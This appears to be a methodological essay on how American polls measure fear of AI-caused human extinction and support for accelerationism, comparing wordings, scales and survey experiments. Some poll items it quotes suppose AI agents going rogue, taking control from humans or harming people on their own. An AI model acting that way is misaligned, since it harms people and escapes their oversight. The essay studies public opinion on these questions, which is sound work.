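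The terms also differ in strength. A threat to survival may never be realized. "Destroy humanity" sounds final, but some respondents may take it to mean that AI will ruin work, truth or human decency. "Extinction" is the clearest of the three terms and has the lowest likelihood figure in this table. "Significant harm" is the weakest term. In the Bryson Gillette poll published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), half of adults called it very likely that advanced AI would do humanity significant harm if companies built it "without proper safeguards". Interviews for that poll ended less than three weeks before Yahoo/YouGov's began, but its 50% counts only "very likely", whereas the 53% who expected AI to destroy humanity includes "somewhat likely". It makes sense that harm would seem more likely, because it can fall far short of destruction and because the question asks respondents to assume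 that safeguards have failed or never existed. The result does not measure how likely they think such a failure or absence is.

A time limit greatly lowers the figure. Rethink Priorities' estimates of 9% for 10 years and 22% for 50 years come from questions that differ only in the number of years. Respondents who see both versions may exaggerate the difference, because being asked both suggests that their answers should differ. The same pattern holds for extinction from any cause. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 18% thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end in the next decade, and 51% in the next thousand years. Without a limit, some respondents will think of the next few generations and others of billions of years.

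YouGov's question about AI, which produced the 44% figure, set no time limit, and Rethink Priorities suggests this as a reason the figure was so high. That is plausible, but the answer scales also had different labels. "Somewhat likely" is easier to accept than "moderately likely", so the time limit can't explain the entire 22-point gap between YouGov's figure and Rethink Priorities' 50-year figure.

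Labels matter most when a pollster adds several answers together. In the Politico poll, 17% called the destruction of humanity "almost certain", 20% saw a "significant" risk and 26% a "moderate" one. Sputnik reports the remaining answers as 15% for a small risk and 7% for none. An editor could truthfully report that 17%, 37%, 63% or 78% of Americans see a risk that AI will destroy humanity, depending on which answers the editor counts. The scale has four levels of risk and only one for no risk. People without a firm view may choose "moderate" because it is the middle option. A "moderate" risk of extinction is also an odd idea, since most people would call a 5% chance of a plane crash extremely high.

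About 15% of the Politico sample gave none of these answers, whereas only 2% of Quinnipiac's gave no opinion on human survival. Excluding people without an opinion raises the Politico figure from 63% to 74% (63/85) and the Quinnipiac figure from 73% to 74% (73/98). Politico asked about the size of a risk and Quinnipiac asked about concern, so there is no reason to expect the figures to agree, and the match doesn't confirm either one. The calculation does show that a ten-point gap between headline figures can come entirely from how many people decline to answer.

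The share of people who give no opinion depends on whether the pollster offers "not sure" as an answer. Yahoo/YouGov offered it for most of its questions. When it asked whether the American economy was in a recession, 38% chose "not sure", making it the most common answer. If so many people are unsure about the economy they live in, a low share of undecided answers about the end of humanity deserves some suspicion. When a poll leaves out "not sure", undecided people are spread over the other answers, and nobody can tell afterwards which ones they chose.

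Ranking questions give the lowest figures because they record only the threat each respondent puts first. Someone who gives nuclear war a 30% chance of ending humanity and AI a 25% chance is counted only under nuclear war. In Rethink Priorities' poll, 4% chose AI, which placed it behind nuclear war, climate change, an asteroid impact and a pandemic (8%). That 4% is not the share of Americans who fear extinction from AI, since 22% in the same survey thought it at least moderately likely within 50 years.

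A threat gets a higher share when respondents can choose more than one. In August 2025, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) let respondents select up to three likely causes of extinction from a list that ran from nuclear war to the bees dying out and a zombie apocalypse. "Robots / artificial intelligence" got 16%, four times Rethink Priorities' figure, and nuclear war got 55%. AI again came fifth, so the order of threats is fairly steady between the two polls even though the percentages differ.

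A pollster can also ask about extinction without mentioning AI. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, asks people to write down three events that "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". In its latest survey, in 2026, 34% mentioned AI, robots or computers, up from 7% in December 2022. The sample was only 300 people on Prolific, an online platform, and the group doesn't consider the 34% very meaningful. Asking for three events also pushes people to name three, so some may add AI only after listing nuclear war and an asteroid.

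Just naming a threat seems to make it more worrying. In April 2023, before mentioning any cause, YouGov asked people how concerned they were about the end of the human race, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Later in the poll, 46% said this about AI ending the human race and 66% about nuclear weapons doing so. These answers are inconsistent, because anyone concerned about extinction by nuclear weapons should be at least as concerned about extinction from any cause. YouGov compares this to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a detailed story more probable than a vague one that includes it. Asking about AI by name will therefore produce more concern than people had before the question, though the difference here was only 3 points.

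### Separating wording from date and sample

Opinion changes over time, so polls from 2023 and 2026 would differ even with identical questions. YouGov's question about AI ending the human race provides the clearest measure of this. The share at least somewhat concerned was 46% in April 2023, and MarketingProfs reports that it was 36% in a survey of 1,110 adults around the start of December 2024. Time and the surrounding questions can evidently shift a result by about ten points, which is a lot, but far less than the 69 points between the top and bottom of the table.

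Both September 2026 polls came after alarming news about AI. Quinnipiac University mentions "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", and The Express Tribune notes that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower development of advanced AI. The Argument finished its interviews in early June, before most of this. Some of the gap between its 27% and the Politico poll's 63% may reflect a real change in opinion, but nobody can say how much, because the two polls also differed in wording, answer options and population.

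Comparing The Argument with Yahoo/YouGov is more instructive. Both results are about what is "likely", but the figure was 27% in The Argument's poll (June 2026) and 53% in Yahoo/YouGov's (October 2025). News between the two polls probably raised concern, if it had any effect, so the dates can't easily explain why the later figure is lower.

The difference in the populations polled can't explain much of the 26-point gap either. The Argument polled registered voters, who tend to be older than adults in general, and older people are less worried about extinction. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. (This is the reverse of the age gap in the AI Policy Institute's poll, where older voters were more concerned than excited about AI. Older people may dislike AI more but worry less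 that it will end humanity.) Replacing five in every hundred respondents from the youngest group with five from the oldest would lower the result by only 1.5 points.

The remaining possible causes are the use of "destroy humanity" versus "go extinct", the answer options, the question's place in the survey, and differences between the two pollsters' respondents. The table can't separate their effects. The wording seems most likely to be the main cause, since Yahoo/YouGov's respondents rated a series of statements about the future of AI, which encourages people to call each one likely.

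Quinnipiac and Public First can be compared more fairly. Both polled adults during the same period of bad news, so the date and the population hardly matter. But Quinnipiac normally uses live telephone interviewers, while Public First used an online survey. One pollster also asked about concern, while the other asked about the size of a risk. The ten-point gap could come from any of these differences.

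An online panel with too many AI users can, perhaps unexpectedly, overstate the fear of extinction. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. The two groups were about equally concerned about nuclear weapons (70% and 69%), so frequent users were not simply more anxious people. At those rates, if frequent users replaced non-users in 10% of a sample, the poll would overstate concern by 2.6 points. AI users were a smaller and more curious group in 2023 than they are now, and the pattern may since have faded.

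Party affects the answers less than the wording of the question does. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's voters.

### YouGov's re-test

Survey researchers often worry that earlier questions influence answers to later ones, and YouGov had good reason to worry about this in April 2023. At the start of that month, it asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were, if at all, that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Just before that, it had asked them whether AI would overtake human intelligence and then about a six-month pause in AI development. The pause question quoted an open letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". On the question about the end of the human race, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. Critics on social media and in the press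 objected to the setup.

YouGov repeated the poll a few days later with 1,000 adult citizens and changed several things at once. It dropped the question about intelligence and moved the pause question to after the one on extinction. The new poll began by asking about the end of humanity from any cause, over periods from ten years to a million years. It listed AI with eight other threats, including an asteroid and an alien invasion. It also asked how likely AI was to end humanity before asking about concern, and the 10% who answered "impossible" were not asked the second question. This prevented them from answering "somewhat concerned" just because the question assumed the danger was real.

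After all this, 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned. The total was 46% both times.

The re-test is good evidence that the original figure didn't depend on the alarming letter. It is weaker evidence about the effect of wording, because YouGov mostly changed what came before the question and kept the central phrase about the end of the human race roughly the same. The changes may also have canceled out. Removing the letter should lower concern, but starting the survey with the death of everyone on Earth could well raise it. With 1,000 respondents the margin of error is about 3 points, so an effect of that size could also have gone unnoticed.

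A split-sample experiment avoids the problem. The pollster randomly splits one sample in half and gives each half a different version of the question. The versions differ in only one way, so any difference in the answers beyond chance must come from that change. YouGov did this for the pause question in the same survey, but not for the extinction question.

Pollsters can run such experiments cheaply inside an ordinary poll. Yahoo/YouGov's October 2025 survey included one about the demolition of the East Wing of the White House to make room for a ballroom. Half the sample also read President Trump's promise that the building would be more beautiful than ever. Approval was 26% in both halves, and disapproval was 57% without the promise and 59% with it. Each half had about 885 people and the poll's published margin of error was ±3.1 points, so the margin on the difference between the halves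 is about 6 points (3.1 × √2 for each half, and × √2 again for the difference). An experiment of that size would miss small effects but would easily detect a gap like the one between "destroy humanity" and "go extinct" in the table.

Pollsters need to test their descriptions of AI in the same way. In early 2023, Monmouth University found that 9% of adults expected AI to do more good than harm, and 41% expected more harm than good. A few months later, Rethink Priorities found that 48% expected more good and 31% more harm. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves". Rethink Priorities suspects that this made people imagine something hostile, though it also offered more answer options than Monmouth did. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) tests whether human-like language about AI changes people's answers, including to questions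 about loss of human control. Pollsters could adapt that design for extinction questions, where the difference between "AI systems" and "machines that think for themselves" might matter even more.

### Agreeing with a statement

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority is a tempting survey question because it is short and well known. On 2 and 3 June 2023, days after the statement appeared, Rethink Priorities showed it to 2,407 adults on Prolific and asked both whether they agreed or disagreed with it and whether they supported or opposed it. Half of the respondents saw the agree/disagree question first and half saw the support/oppose question first, and the order of the answers was also random.

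| Format | In favor | Neutral | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree or disagree | 59% | 12% | 26% |
| Support or oppose | 58% | 18% | 22% |

The wording made almost no difference to the majority, but it moved some people between the neutral and negative answers. Perhaps "oppose" sounds like taking action against the statement, so people who mildly disagree prefer to call themselves neutral.

The near-identical majorities are little evidence for or against acquiescence bias, because both formats present one statement and invite the respondent to approve of it. Someone who tends to say yes will agree in one format and support in the other. The statement is also very hard to reject, because it commits nobody to a policy or a sacrifice. Rethink Priorities warns that people who agree with it may not agree with particular policies. Nor is the 59% the share of Americans who expect AI to kill them.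 In the same survey, 68% worried at most a little about AI in their daily lives, and the most common estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was around 1%.

A pollster can measure acquiescence by giving the statement to one random half of a sample and its opposite to the other. Let *a* be the share of people who agree with anything, and *s* the share of everyone else who sincerely believe the statement. If nobody is neutral, the two halves will agree at these rates:

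statement: *a* + (1 − *a*)*s*

opposite: *a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *s*)

The two rates add up to 1 + *a*. If 59% of one half agree with the statement and 51% of the other half (a hypothetical figure) agree with its opposite, the sum is 110%. Then *a* is 10%, and *s* is (0.59 − 0.10)/0.90, or about 54%. That is still a majority, but a much narrower one than 59% to 26%.

Yahoo/YouGov's 2025 poll unintentionally comes close to being such a test. Android Central reports that 61% of respondents thought it likely that "AI will continue to improve, but it will never surpass human intelligence". In the same list, 63% thought it likely that AI's intellect will outgrow human control. These figures add up to 124%, so at least 24% of respondents must have called both outcomes likely, though it is hard to see how both could come true.

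Some of these people were probably agreeing with whatever came next. Others may have read "somewhat likely" as "quite possible", and two incompatible things can both be quite possible. The Android Central columnist, who thinks machines have no intelligence, says he would have given mostly the same answers as the majority. So contradictory answers don't have to come from fraud or boredom.

As a rough upper guess, suppose the full 24% would have called any statement on the list likely. They would account for 24 of the 53 points for "AI will destroy humanity", and the other 29 would come from the remaining 76% of the sample. That would mean 38% of the people who answered with some care called the statement likely. This is only an illustration, but the lower figure would close a good part of the gap to The Argument's 27%.

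### People or machines

A poll question about extinction can leave open who or what would cause it. MIRI and others who argue that AI poses an extinction risk are mainly concerned with AI systems that act against human wishes, but respondents may be thinking of a dictator with an army of drones or a terrorist who uses AI to help make a virus.

Quinnipiac's September poll asked whether respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Of those polled, 52% chose people using AI, 33% chose autonomous agents, 2% volunteered that there would be no harm, and 12% had no opinion. Since 73% were concerned about human survival in the earlier result, at least 40% of the sample must have been concerned about survival without choosing autonomous agents as the greater concern. Anyone who cites the 73% as support for MIRI's argument should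 mention this group.

People in the 52% may also fear AI that acts by itself, since the group includes anyone who finds both prospects terrifying but human misuse very slightly worse. It would therefore be just as wrong to conclude that only a third of Americans fear AI that acts by itself. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), on a poll from the same month, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, which is compatible with this result. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, commented that Americans are "much more worried" about misuse by people, but the question shows only that more people put misuse first, not how much more it worries them.

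The choice also covers harm to humanity in general, not extinction. A respondent might expect most of the harm to come from people, because fraud and surveillance already happen, and still think that only an AI acting on its own could cause human extinction.

### A recommended set of questions

No single question can measure belief, fear and priorities together. The six questions below would take a respondent a few minutes and would avoid most of the problems above.

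1. "What, if anything, do you think could cause human extinction in the next 100 years?" This should come first, before any mention of AI, and respondents should answer in their own words. It adapts the Existential Risk Observatory's question, but "if anything" lets people leave the space empty, so they don't have to invent three disasters.

2. "Human extinction means that no human beings are left alive. How likely is it that each of the following will cause human extinction in the next 50 years?" The list should contain nuclear war, a pandemic, climate change, an asteroid and AI, in random order. The answers should be "very likely", "more likely than not", "unlikely but a real possibility", "very unlikely or impossible" and "not sure". Rating every threat gives both a level and a ranking, so nobody has to choose between a headline of 4% and one of 53%. "More likely than not" has a plainer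 meaning than "somewhat likely". The third answer is for people who put the risk at 5% or 10%, who hold much of the extinction-risk view but vanish from a poll that counts only "likely".

3. "How likely is it that AI will permanently take control of the world away from human beings in the next 50 years?" The answers should be the same as for the second question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of the audience at a talk by Nate Soares at Harvard, adapted a question from a survey of AI researchers and asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". That phrase captures the extinction-risk view well, but it is a mouthful for the general public. It also combines two outcomes, and a person might think one of them far more likely than the other.

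4. "In your daily life, how much do you worry that AI will cause human extinction?" The answers should run from "not at all" to "a great deal". Rethink Priorities used a similar question about the negative effects of AI in general. Asking separately about worry keeps it apart from judgments of likelihood, which "concerned" mixes together.

5. "Which worries you more: people using AI to harm humanity, or AI systems harming humanity on their own?" Quinnipiac asked much the same. The pollster should add "both equally" and "neither" as printed options, since otherwise people who fear both have to pick one and people who fear neither have to speak up.

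6. "Which comes closer to your view? Governments should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. Or: governments should give priority to other problems, because extinction from AI is too unlikely." The two positions should appear in random order, with "not sure" as a third answer. This replaces agreement with the Center for AI Safety's statement, so a habit of saying yes no longer helps one side. The second position needs testing, because some people would give priority to other problems for reasons other than probability.

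Pollsters could also usefully ask, at the end, how much respondents had heard about the arguments before, as the Harvard study did. People who have never heard of the idea may be guessing, so their answers belong in a separate column.

To compare the results with older polls, a pollster should ask a random half of the sample YouGov's 2023 question instead of the AI item in the second question. That would show how much of any difference from 2023 comes from the new wording. A pollster with room for only one question should ask the second and publish the share who gave each answer.

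## Asking whether people share accelerationist views

Unlike human extinction, effective accelerationism is probably unfamiliar to most people outside technology circles. No representative survey appears to have asked about the movement by name. Pollsters instead ask about substitutes, such as a quotation from a supporter, a choice between speed and limits, or a race with China. The share of Americans who seem to be accelerationists ranges from 2% to 35%, depending on the substitute.

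### Recognition of the label

The name puzzled people even on Twitter, where the movement began. The New Atlantis reports that multiple users responded to the launch by asking, with an expletive, what e/acc was.

Surveys about effective altruism, the movement that the name e/acc makes fun of, suggest how a recognition question would turn out. *Pulse*, by the think tank Rethink Priorities, surveyed 4,890 American adults between July and September 2024 and estimated that 12% of adults would pick "effective altruism" from a list as a term they had heard. Respondents who picked it and said they understood it then had to explain it in their own words. Judging by the explanations, only 1–2% of adults knew roughly what it was, and less than 1% knew clearly. In the same list, 8% claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up.

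A pollster who skips these checks can overstate familiarity with a term several times over. YouGov once reported that 22% of Americans were familiar with effective altruism. In response, *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* reports a survey of 6,130 people in which 19% claimed to know the term, but only 2.6% still counted as familiar after the strictest checks.

"Effective accelerationism" also consists of words that sound familiar, so many people would probably claim to know it. If 8% of adults say they recognize an invented term, a poll in which 8% say they recognize e/acc doesn't show that anybody has heard of it. YouGov's *Familiarity with Terms* (2024) offers a more careful set of answers, letting people say they use a term regularly, know what it is but don't regularly use it, have heard of it without knowing what it is, or have never heard of it. A poll on e/acc could use those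 answers, add an invented term to the list and ask people who say they know e/acc to explain it. It would also need a huge sample. If 1% of adults know the term, 1,000 interviews would find about ten of them, and finding 200 would take about 20,000.

People in the field don't know all of its vocabulary either. *My hobby*, a blog post about informal surveys, describes asking 38 people at NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, in late 2024 what AGI stands for. Only 63% knew that it stands for artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do nearly any mental task a human can. This is a rough sample, but the result makes it risky to assume that all AI researchers know the name of a movement from Twitter.

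Asking people to label themselves creates another problem, because the labels can be insulting. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives "doomer" and "accelerationist" as examples of name-calling in a debate that has begun to turn tribal. Few people will pick an insult from a list, even if it describes their opinion. One label may also deter people more than the other. According to an interview summarized by Qureshi, "doomer" has become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley, so a survey of technology workers that used these words could undercount people who fear extinction.

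### Technology workers and online polls

Accelerationists are probably easiest to find among technology workers and founders, but surveys of these groups usually cover other topics. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April about how much value they gain from AI tools (METR, 2026). Only 48 of them were founders or managers, so a result for that group would have a margin of error of about ±14 points even if METR had drawn them at random. A large 2026 survey by Lenny's Newsletter, a publication for people who build technology products, covered mood at work, and 77% of respondents picked at least one positive and one negative emotion about AI. People who feel both ways would be hard to sort into accelerationists and doomers.

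Online communities run their own polls. In *Polls on de accelerating AI*, from the Effective Altruism Forum, five of the 39 voters (13%) wanted nobody ever to build AGI. The author warns that the sample could be badly biased, which is right, since few accelerationists are likely to vote there. A poll posted by an e/acc account would presumably lean toward acceleration.

A made-up example shows how large the bias can be. Suppose 1% of a social network's users are accelerationists, and that they are thirty times as likely as other users to see a poll about AI and vote in it. Accelerationists will then cast 30 votes for every 99 from other users, or 23% of the total. Collecting a hundred times as many votes would not change that share.

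Counting social-media profiles that include "e/acc" would measure self-identification more directly. But one person can have several accounts, and the label may reflect fashion more than belief. Santiago Cortés's *E/acc rising* compares the technology world's turnover of ideologies to fast fashion, with e/acc replacing effective altruism.

Self-selected samples can still show that an opinion exists and what reasons people give for it. The interview that Qureshi summarizes mentions a small group of AI researchers who don't mind, or would even prefer, a future run by AIs. Pollsters can't estimate a percentage from that, but they can learn that some people building AI share Verdon's indifference to biology and that a question about it would be worth writing.

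### A statement in favor of acceleration

The closest thing to a representative measure of accelerationism is a statement in Rethink Priorities' *Pulse* that people should speed up AI as much as possible to gain its benefits, and not focus on the risks. Respondents said how much they agreed with this and with statements about the dangers and ethics of AI.

When Rethink Priorities repeated the questions with 2,818 adults between February and April 2025, acceleration averaged −0.3 on a scale from −3 to +3. The statement that AI poses significant danger averaged 1.2, and one about biased algorithms and privacy averaged 1.4. Rethink Priorities estimated that over two thirds of adults would rate any of the risk statements above acceleration.

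An average can't show how many people agree. An average of −0.3 could mean that 35% of people answered +1 and 65% answered −1, or that 30% answered −1 and everyone else answered 0, in which case nobody agreed. So the result supports "Americans lean slightly against acceleration" but doesn't show what share of them are accelerationists.

The statement also combines a wish for speed with a lack of interest in risk, but some accelerationists are concerned about risk. In 2024, agreement with acceleration had a correlation of −0.34 with agreement that AI could be a serious danger to humanity. That is fairly weak, since −1 would mean that the two views always oppose each other, so many people could accept both statements or neither.

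### Five unnamed quotations

The Institute for Family Studies, an American research organization, tested accelerationists' own words in a survey of almost 6,200 voters, reported in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026). The institute had already warned publicly against blocking state AI laws. Its survey combined a national sample with larger samples in five Republican-leaning states (Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee and Utah) and one swing state (Michigan).

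Respondents first chose the word or phrase closest to their view of AI. "A big threat" got 36%, "concerning" 35%, "intriguing" 21% and "exciting" 8%. They then read quotations from five public figures, in random order and without the speakers' names, and said whether they agreed.

The quotation that drew the most agreement, from 60% of voters, was Pope Leo XIV's call for the builders of AI to "cultivate moral discernment as a fundamental part of their work". The next, at 44%, was a passage in which Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, calls AI "against the working man, his liberty and his worth" and accuses it of installing a rich elite. Fewer voters agreed with the three quotations in favor of AI.

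| Speaker | Main claim | Agree | Disagree | Took neither side | Agree minus disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | AI will speed up science and greatly improve life | 38% | 18% | 44% | +20 |
| David Sacks, White House AI adviser | The US must cut red tape and help its AI companies win | 35% | 21% | 44% | +14 |
| Marc Andreessen, investor | AI may be civilization's best creation, and developing it is a moral obligation | 32% | 31% | 37% | +1 |

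Toscano and Stone conclude that Americans are "skeptical of accelerationism". They call Andreessen's quotation polarizing and say that more people "plausibly" reject it than accept it. Yet none of the three quotations had more opponents than supporters. Sacks's quotation is the closest of the three to an actual accelerationist policy, and voters backed it by five to three.

Andreessen's one-point lead is really a tie. The margin of error on the gap between agreement (*a*) and disagreement (*d*) in the same sample is

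1.96 × √((*a* + *d* − (*a* − *d*)²)/*n*)

With *a* = 0.32 and *d* = 0.31, that comes to about 2 points even if all 6,200 voters had been a simple random sample. The national sample was smaller, and the text of the brief doesn't give its size, the field dates, the weighting or the name of the polling company.

Any conclusion about what Americans as a whole think is shaky because so many respondents took no side. For Altman's and Sacks's quotations, they outnumbered those who agreed. Some may have been undecided, while others may have found the passage confusing or agreed with only part of it.

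Respondents could easily agree with only part of either passage. Andreessen's makes at least three claims: that AI matters as much as electricity, that people shouldn't fear it, and that they have a duty to develop it. A voter who thinks AI is the most important invention in a century and is terrified of it can't express both views in one answer. Sacks's passage combines a goal (American companies should win) with a method (less red tape), and plenty of voters may want the first without the second. Replacing Andreessen's passage with three short questions would show which claim people object to. I suspect it's the moral duty, since even a keen user of AI might not feel obliged to spread it.

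Agreeing with the quotations on the other side doesn't show that someone opposes accelerationism either. An accelerationist could agree with the Pope, because thinking carefully about right and wrong doesn't require slowing down. Hawley's complaint is about work, freedom and wealth, so someone could agree with all of it and still consider extinction from AI a fantasy.

Toscano and Stone's comparison between quotations is better supported. Hiding the names kept respondents from simply siding with their party, and the random order favored none of the five speakers. Warnings about AI still got more support than praise of it. Acquiescence bias could also have inflated agreement with Andreessen. If 5% of respondents agreed with everything, the rest gave him 27 points of agreement and 31 of disagreement, and it would be about right to call his quotation "plausibly" rejected.

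The paper also cites the comments at the end of the survey, where several respondents complained that it favored the AI industry. One called it "clearly biased pro-AI", and another wrote that AI was "the ruination of the entire world". Very few comments were positive and dozens were negative, though they weren't formally coded. This is decent evidence that the questions didn't strike respondents as an attack on AI. It is weaker evidence about voters in general, because people who write comments are usually angrier than those who don't. Someone who hates AI may also find a neutral question too favorable to it.

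Voters' opinions of AI and of accelerationist policy overlap less than the authors imply. Only 29% found AI intriguing or exciting, but 35% agreed with Sacks. So at least 6% of voters called AI concerning or a big threat and still wanted to clear the way for American companies. They may dislike AI but like the idea of China controlling it even less.

The survey's policy questions are stronger evidence that voters oppose the accelerationist program. Sixty-two percent of American voters wanted state governments to be free to regulate AI, which supporters of federal "preemption" want to prevent. About 80% wanted Congress to make AI companies legally liable for harms to children, and 76% wanted employers to report layoffs caused by AI. Support for penalties depended on the harm, with 70% in favor if a chatbot convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide, 69% if an AI system went rogue and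 shut down a power plant, and 43% if an AI system gave a student wrong answers. But voters can want AI companies to be liable, as carmakers are, without wanting AI development to slow down.

### The candidate experiment

Toscano and Stone also tested whether a politician's position on AI would affect votes. Each respondent read about one candidate for the 2026 elections in their district. The researchers randomly assigned the candidate a party and one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harms to children, limiting state regulation of AI, or speeding up permits for power plants that supply AI data centers. Respondents then said whether this made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. The score for each position is the percentage who said "more likely" minus the percentage who said "less likely".

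Liability for harms to children was popular with both Trump and Harris voters, nationally and in all six states. Democrats strongly opposed candidates who wanted to limit state regulation or speed up power plants, while Republicans nationally were fairly neutral about both positions. In states that Trump won by large margins, voters of both parties opposed Republican candidates who wanted to limit state regulation, but in the states where he did worst, Republican voters favored such candidates.

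Random assignment lets this design show that the candidates' positions changed what people told a pollster, but not that they changed how people voted. The authors advise taking reports of vote-shifting "with a grain of salt". Loyal Republicans who were already going to vote for the Republican can say they are "more likely" to do so when they simply mean that they approve, so a score of +20 doesn't mean 20 extra votes in every hundred. Real voters also hear about prices, immigration and abortion, and may never learn what a candidate thinks about AI permits.

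Some positions were also easier to reject than others, because hardly anyone wants to defend harm to children. No candidate simply wanted AI developed faster. And since every respondent read about some position on AI, the experiment can't show how these candidates would do against one who never mentions the subject.

The state results probably have wide margins of error. Suppose the institute interviewed 800 people in a state, half of them Republican-aligned. Splitting those 400 among three positions leaves about 133 for each. If 60% of them said the position would affect their vote one way or the other, the score's margin of error would be about ±13 points. The authors sorted the states into red, purple and blue after noticing that Republicans in their six states differed from Republicans elsewhere. A pattern found that way should be tested in a new survey before anyone relies on it.

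The institute's summary claims more than the experiment shows. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* calls accelerationism "a political loser for Republicans". In the full brief, favoring faster permits for power plants reduced support for red-state candidates by at most an "extremely modest" amount, so the claim depends almost entirely on the preemption results. A conservative may oppose preemption because it takes power from the states, regardless of the technology. The brief's statement that "absolutely no pro-AI positions" help politicians is also hard to reconcile with the support for preemption among blue-state Republicans.

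### Adding China, jobs or innovation

Many polls give a reason for developing AI quickly, most often competition with China. In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters whether AI should be developed carefully, to manage risks to the United States, or rapidly, to stay ahead of countries like China. About 8 in 10 chose careful development, including a majority of every group, and 2 in 10 chose rapid development (Balara, 2025, *Fox News Poll*).

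Careful development need not be slow, although the headline on that story reads "go slow". Some accelerationists regard safety work as simply good engineering. The Fox question probably understates how many people want AI to advance quickly as long as somebody checks it, because "rapid" sounds reckless next to "careful". The same poll included a stricter test of accelerationism, which asked who should regulate AI. Only about 1 in 10 voters said that nobody should.

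Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* asked 6,594 people in online panels on 11 March 2026 whether the government's more important priority should be helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limits tech companies' profits, or giving tech companies incentives so that America "outcompetes the rest of the world". Helping workers got 58%, incentives got 20%, and 22% weren't sure.

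The two options have very different drawbacks. Helping workers means that companies earn less, while beating other countries means "eliminating jobs in the US". Given that wording, it is almost surprising that 20% chose competition. The result is good evidence that people put workers before tech companies. It gives little information about how fast they want AI to develop, because a government could pay for retraining and encourage innovation at the same time.

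Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports a milder version of the question from August 2026, in which 59% favored strict regulation because of AI's risks and 25% favored minimal regulation to promote innovation. The wording gives one reason for each option and mentions no downside to either, which may be why support was slightly higher.

An older poll measured how the China argument affected the same people's answers. In May 2024, McLaughlin & Associates surveyed 2,000 registered voters online for America's New Majority Project. According to the project's *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat*, respondents first chose between letting Americans develop AI "as quickly as possible" and limiting its development. The pollster then told them that slowing down could make China and its Communist Party the world leader in AI, and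 asked which was the greater risk to Americans' safety. Of the respondents, 43% chose Chinese leadership in AI and 36% chose rapid American development. Next, 74% said they had no trust at all in the Communist Party to comply with an international agreement to limit AI. The pollster then asked the original question again.

| | As quickly as possible | Limits | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the China questions | 19% | 66% | 15% |
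| After the China questions | 33% | 50% | 17% |

Two questions about China cut the lead for limits from 47 points to 17. The sponsor describes this as 14% of Americans changing their opinion, but 14 points is the net change, and more people could have switched in both directions. Some respondents may also have changed their answer out of politeness, since they had just read one side of the argument and the repeated question began with "Now", which implies that a new answer is welcome. A split-sample experiment, with only half the respondents seeing the China questions, would have been a cleaner test. The poll is too old to show how many people want AI developed quickly today, but the size of the shift is a reason for caution about any poll question that mentions China.

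The argument worked mostly on older people. Among baby boomers and their elders, support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose from 14% to 30%. Among Generation Z, the youngest adults, it went from 34% to 35%. Nearly nine in ten of the older group had no trust in the Communist Party, compared with 30% of the younger one. (The youngest group had fewer than 300 people in it. Careless answers from young volunteers could explain part of the difference.)

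This helps explain a contradiction between other polls. In Rethink Priorities' 2025 survey, where the reason given for speed was AI's benefits, people aged 65 and over were especially negative about acceleration, and those aged 18 to 24 were slightly positive. In the Fox poll, where the reason was China, voters aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to choose speed. Different people seem to support acceleration depending on the reason given. A young person who wants new medicines and a retired person who wants to beat China would both count as accelerationists, though they might agree on very little else.

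Forced-choice questions also fail to identify people who want both things. In AP-NORC's September 2026 poll, people rated several government goals separately. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about 8 in 10 adults considered it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China, so at least 3 in 10 adults rated both control and innovation highly. A poll that makes these people choose will probably record most of them as opposing faster development.

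Support for staying ahead of China depends on what people are asked to weigh against it. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's finding that Americans are split on whether it is acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind in order to reduce the risk to humanity. Trump voters were particularly keen on staying ahead. But when Blue Rose Research asked people to choose between competition and help for workers, Trump voters chose help for workers by 50% to 24%.

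### From 2% to 35%

The estimates of support look less contradictory when each one stands next to its question.

| Question | Answer counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is AI moving too fast, too slowly or at the right pace? | Too slowly | 2% to 8% | Three polls, 2026 |
| Is it a good idea to build superintelligent AI? | Yes | 6% | *My hobby* |
| Who should regulate AI? | Nobody | About 10% | Balara |
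| Develop AI as quickly as possible, or limit it? | As quickly as possible | 19% | America's New Majority Project, 2024 |
| Advance rapidly to stay ahead of China, or be careful? | Rapidly | About 20% | Balara |
| Outcompete other countries, or help workers? | Outcompete | 20% | Blue Rose Research |
| Minimal regulation for innovation, or strict regulation? | Minimal | 25% | Rutgers |
| Is developing AI a moral obligation? (Andreessen) | Agree | 32% | Toscano and Stone |
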